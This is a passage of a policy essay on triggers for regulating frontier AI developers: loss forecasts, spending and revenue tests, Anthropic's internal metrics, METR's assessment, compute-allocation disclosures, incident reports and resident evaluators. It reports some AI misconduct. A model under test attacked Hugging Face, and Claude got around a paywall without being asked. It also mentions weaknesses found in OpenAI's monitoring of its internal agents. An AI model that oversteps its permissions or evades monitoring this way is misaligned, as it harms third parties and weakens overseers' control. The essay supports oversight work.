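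Forecasts could provide some of this information before the model is trained. A developer can train several small models, measure how their loss falls as compute increases, and extend the curve to the planned run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss this way, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Companies already have good reason to make such forecasts before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run. Forecasts are less reliable when a developer changes its training methods between the small runs and the large one. Some innovations also help mainly at large scale, as Davidson describes, so a forecast from small runs could underestimate how capable the planned model will be.

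Getting from loss to general capability is harder. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its loss and release date, and it explained 90% of the variation among his 19 models. That would be good enough for a rough filter if progress after pretraining stayed steady, but it hasn't always. At Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, a model with GPT-4o's loss should have scored about

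127 + 6.9 × (11/12) ≈ 133

by April 2025, 11 months after GPT-4o. OpenAI released o3 that month with almost the same loss, and it scored 149. The forecast would have been wrong by 16 points, which is about a year of progress at the frontier. It would have failed exactly when a new training method was changing what models could do.

No one can reliably predict a particular danger from general capability. After OpenAI published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the risks of advanced AI for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Pachocki says much the same about the range that worries him, and adds that developers may not be testing for the new abilities today.

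A government could still ask companies to forecast a model's loss before a large training run, then compare the forecast with the result. A company that wanted to avoid attention would have to predict a weaker model than it expected, and evaluators would see the error within months if they could measure the pretrained model themselves. One bad forecast would prove little, but a company whose models were always stronger than it had predicted would deserve a closer look.

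Another approach is to accept that the results come late and delay the use of the model. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan connects his measurements to a proposal by Dario Amodei that companies wait for a time after training a new frontier model before using it to develop stronger AI. Evaluators could test the model during the wait, while their results could still influence what happens next. The delay would not help with dangers that arise during training or testing. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not yet released.

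## Could facts about the developer replace compute as the trigger?

A law that applies only after somebody has measured a finished model comes too late for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers could instead apply the rules to the company once it is large enough to do frontier research, whatever it is training.

### The case for regulating companies

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House science office and then joined OpenAI, made this case with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that much of the danger doesn't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a highly capable agent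 lacks secret information about biological weapons that a weaker model in the same company has. Dozens of small models working together might match one large model, even though each took little compute to train.

American law regulates some industries by product and others by company. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a sound product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and uses them to build and monitor others, so one bad model can damage the rest.

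Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer regularly report any major new ability or dangerous tendency it has found in the models it is training, storing or running. It might also have to report sooner if it made a decision likely to make its systems much more capable. A developer would also have no reason to avoid looking for dangers, as it would if the law applied only to models already known to be dangerous.

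Their sample trigger is $1 billion of spending on general-purpose AI research and development, either in the previous calendar year or planned for the current one. It is harder to stay below this threshold than one for a single training run. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $160 million and $370 million, so a company with $1 billion could pay for at least two runs just below the American threshold. To stay below the spending threshold, it would have to do less research or conceal some of it.

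Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but the company spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in one quarter. Even if only a fifth of that went to research, Anthropic's research spending would have passed $1 billion in three months.

A developer could try to divide its research among several companies, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this trick. Banking rules, for instance, treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such evasion to be obvious, since so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

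### Who falls outside

The more serious objection is that a test of company size misses small developers, which may eventually build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and write that if such models spread far behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer". Strict rules on who may possess or use a model might then be necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They also argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk would continue to appear at those companies first.

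A fixed spending limit also loses track of a given capability faster than a fixed compute threshold does. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold a year and the price of computation halves every two years. The cost of the necessary training then falls by a factor of

3 × √2 ≈ 4.2

each year. Training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240 million in a year and $56 million in two. (A research budget also pays for salaries and failed experiments, which may not get cheaper as quickly.) At the frontier the opposite happens. The leaders' budgets keep growing, so they stay above the limit without anyone having to update it.

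A spending trigger can miss new companies because financial accounts show only past spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan include planned spending for this reason, but the regulator then depends on what the company says it plans to spend. Foreign developers may publish no reliable accounts. They also don't need to spend anything like $1 billion on a capable model. On the earlier estimates, Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6 cost about $15 million to $31 million to train, though Xiaomi's research budget would have to cover much more than that one run.

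### The revenue test in California

California's SB 53 already includes a test of company size. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The extra duties of large developers, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

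The table shows how four tests apply to two imaginary companies. The first earns and spends billions of dollars but keeps every training run just below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The second has one model above the threshold and spends $2 billion a year on research, but it is funded by investors and sells nothing.

| Test | Compute condition | Company condition | Rich company, all runs just below 10^26 | Laboratory with no revenue |
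|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, duties of large developers | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered, though lighter duties apply |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, main duties | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research above $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered |
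| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | None | AI research above $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered |

Revenue is a poor guide to danger because a laboratory can do years of frontier research before it sells anything. It does show which firms can afford to comply, which is useful for sparing small ones. Research spending is a better guide to danger. Singer and colleagues write that the choice of which companies to cover is one of those that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

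The federal government may also choose to regulate companies. According to Lawfare, executive branch officials are considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. To apply the rules, someone would still have to define which companies are frontier developers.

### What Anthropic measures inside the company

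A company's size is only a rough sign of what it is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, presents three measurements intended to show outsiders more: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and stop its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

The first measurement separates work in which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads, meaning that it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic put the share of its research and development that Claude leads at 26% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

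Anthropic's compute estimates cover one week, 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work took about 12% of the compute for research and development, and safety work about 6%. The 12% and the 26% measure different things, since a project led by an AI system can need far fewer chips than one led by people, or far more.

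Measuring agents matters because one agent can hand parts of its task to dozens of others, which makes their work harder for a person to follow. A company that gave its agents more freedom without improving oversight would become more dangerous even if it trained nothing new, and no compute threshold would reflect that change.

A rise in AI's share of research could also give a government early warning that better training methods could soon make its compute threshold out of date. But a company has to judge for itself when Claude "led" a piece of work, and a competitor could use a different standard. A law that used the share as a trigger would need a common definition, and even then a developer could keep its share down by having employees formally approve decisions that the AI had made.

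### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the effect of this automation in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

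METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the result was 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

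METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. An official who followed only the compute totals of Anthropic's models would therefore have seen no reason for the company's progress to speed up.

Other compute may have mattered more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

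software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46, so the gain is less than half as large. Tadepalli uses this kind of reasoning to estimate that AI accounts for under 50% of the acceleration, and he favours rules that limit research compute. The legal thresholds mostly don't cover this compute, because they count the operations that go into a particular model and not the experiments that led to its design.

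The public can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The removed material included important intermediate measurements, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. A government would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to decide how fast to lower a compute threshold. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings relied on the missing evidence.

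Anthropic's summaries had left out relevant doubts before. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that document put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

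Problems had also turned up earlier, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

A law could use research acceleration as a trigger, much as Anthropic's voluntary policy does. But evaluators who had spent months inside the company could not say with confidence whether its acceleration had passed a limit of two, because plausible values ranged from 1.3 to 3. Such an estimate is more useful for prompting questions than for deciding who has legal duties.

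### Counting a whole company's compute

The division of compute is probably the easiest of the three things Anthropic measures for an outsider to check. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage that Wheatley quotes. METR had planned to examine how the company split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

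Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose making such checks routine. Their Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures would work in four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and data, and any AI agents that the job started.
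2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs by whether they could make the company's AI more capable. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and likely errors. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
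4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures under rules that penalize misreporting. They would start with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures or a specific legal duty.

They give two invented examples, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has agreed to slow down.

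| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the first example, 4 of the 68 percentage points spent on research go to safety and similar work. That is about 6%, which matches the share Anthropic reported for July.

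This approach still uses compute as the signal but measures it across the whole company instead of a single training run. The total would then include much of what the thresholds omit, such as failed experiments, the training of the company's own teacher models, and the inference its agents use for research. Chip-hours are also easier to determine than FLOP because they don't depend on how efficiently the chips ran or at what numerical precision. A company could no longer lower its total by dividing the work among several models, but it could still benefit from a competitor's compute by distilling the competitor's model.

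The shares alone would not tell a government how much capabilities research was going on. Suppose the company in the table cuts capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%, counting the customer use that feeds back into training. That is a 3.3-fold reduction. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, the amount used for capabilities will be back at its old level after

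log 3.3 / log 4 ≈ 0.86 years

or about ten months. A legal trigger would have to use the number of chip-hours as well as the percentage.

Classifying research as safety or capabilities is the hardest step, because much of it serves both. Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of these judgements by requiring companies to publish all code and results from the compute they reserve for safety. A company would then have little reason to do secret capabilities work with that compute, since its competitors could use whatever it found.

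Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is reliable enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that, with additional measures, an auditor could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would still be large compared with a legal threshold. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, it would be 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days under the European Commission's assumptions. The disclosures could therefore show whether a company had moved most of its effort away from capabilities, but they couldn't rule out a single undeclared run.

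The proposal is also very new. In a post published the next day under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are "not very confident in any given detail". They estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year, a delay they consider too short to make AI safe.

A company-wide measure could instead trigger a slowdown only when one seemed necessary. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, suggests setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff towards serving customers or making automated research safer.

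### Incident reports

An incident report describes something a model has done, so it can reveal a danger that nobody thought to measure. Reporting rules don't have to depend on compute or company size, but California's do, because they cover only frontier models. The state's definition of an incident also excluded the Hugging Face attack.

Less dramatic events can be informative too. Bot Mutiny reports that, during an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to obtain vote counts from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says it accessed no individual voter records. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so the case would probably not qualify under California's definition. A regulator that received many such reports could see whether a company's agents were becoming harder to control.

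A law could place a developer of any size under closer supervision after a serious incident. That would help with small developers, which no test of spending or revenue covers. But a developer that expected a report to bring new duties would have a reason to avoid looking for incidents or to describe them as harmless. Penalties for concealing incidents might help if someone else was likely to discover them.

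Reports also arrive after the event, so they are much less useful if the first serious failure is a catastrophe than if a smaller failure comes first.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Evaluators working inside a company might notice a problem before it becomes an incident. In September, Dario Amodei called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to do so whatever the others did (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

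In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a federal law that would require evaluators inside frontier companies, risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies wait about nine months after they finish training a model before using it for AI research. Enforcing either delay would require someone inside the company, because outsiders can't see which models its researchers are using.

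Gyges thinks METR in particular can't do this job. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a company could not legally audit it.

The November assessment gives this criticism some support. Anthropic decided what METR could publish and ended the check on compute, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, though a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. Still, METR published a higher estimate of acceleration than Anthropic's public report had given, so the public learned more than it would have otherwise.

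Evaluators can also find weaknesses that no measure of size or compute would reveal. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has repaired the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

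A law could give resident evaluators powers that bank supervisors have and METR lacks, such as the right to see specified records and to report to the government without the company's approval. Officials could see information that would help competitors while keeping it confidential. The evaluators would also assess more than one model at a time. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) already set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, then combine the results for the industry.

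### Which signals work without the developer's help?

Each of these signals is more useful when the developer is open about its work. The table shows what would remain of each signal if the developer refused to supply any information.

| Signal | What the developer normally supplies | What a government could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Accounts and budgets | Purchases of chips and power, large payments, hiring |
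| Revenue | Accounts | Sales, from customers and tax records |
| AI's share of research, and the speed of progress | Internal records and interviews | Faster improvement in released models, some months later |
| Oversight of agents | Access to monitoring systems | Very little until something goes wrong |
| Allocation of compute | Logs of every job | An upper limit, from the number of chips |
| Incidents | Prompt and honest reports | What victims noticed |
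| Resident evaluators' findings | Access to staff and systems | Only that the company refused |

A government can demand records from a company within its jurisdiction and make refusal illegal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could bring out the evidence missing from METR's public report. Officials can also compare the chip use a company declares with the hardware it is known to own. If it owns 100,000 chips, its logs for two weeks should add up to 33.6 million chip-hours, including idle time. A large shortfall would show that the logs were incomplete, but not how the missing chip-hours were used.

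None of these powers applies to a foreign laboratory that doesn't operate or sell in the country. To learn about such a laboratory, officials depend on spies, whistleblowers or an agreement that lets inspectors in.

A small private developer poses a different problem because it could go unnoticed. It might spend $16 million renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would hardly stand out among ordinary business payments, and no law based on a developer's size would require it to disclose the run. Officials might first hear of it from a victim. Victims can sometimes detect an attack even if the developer says nothing. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own test was responsible, but it could not tell whose models had broken in until OpenAI made the connection.
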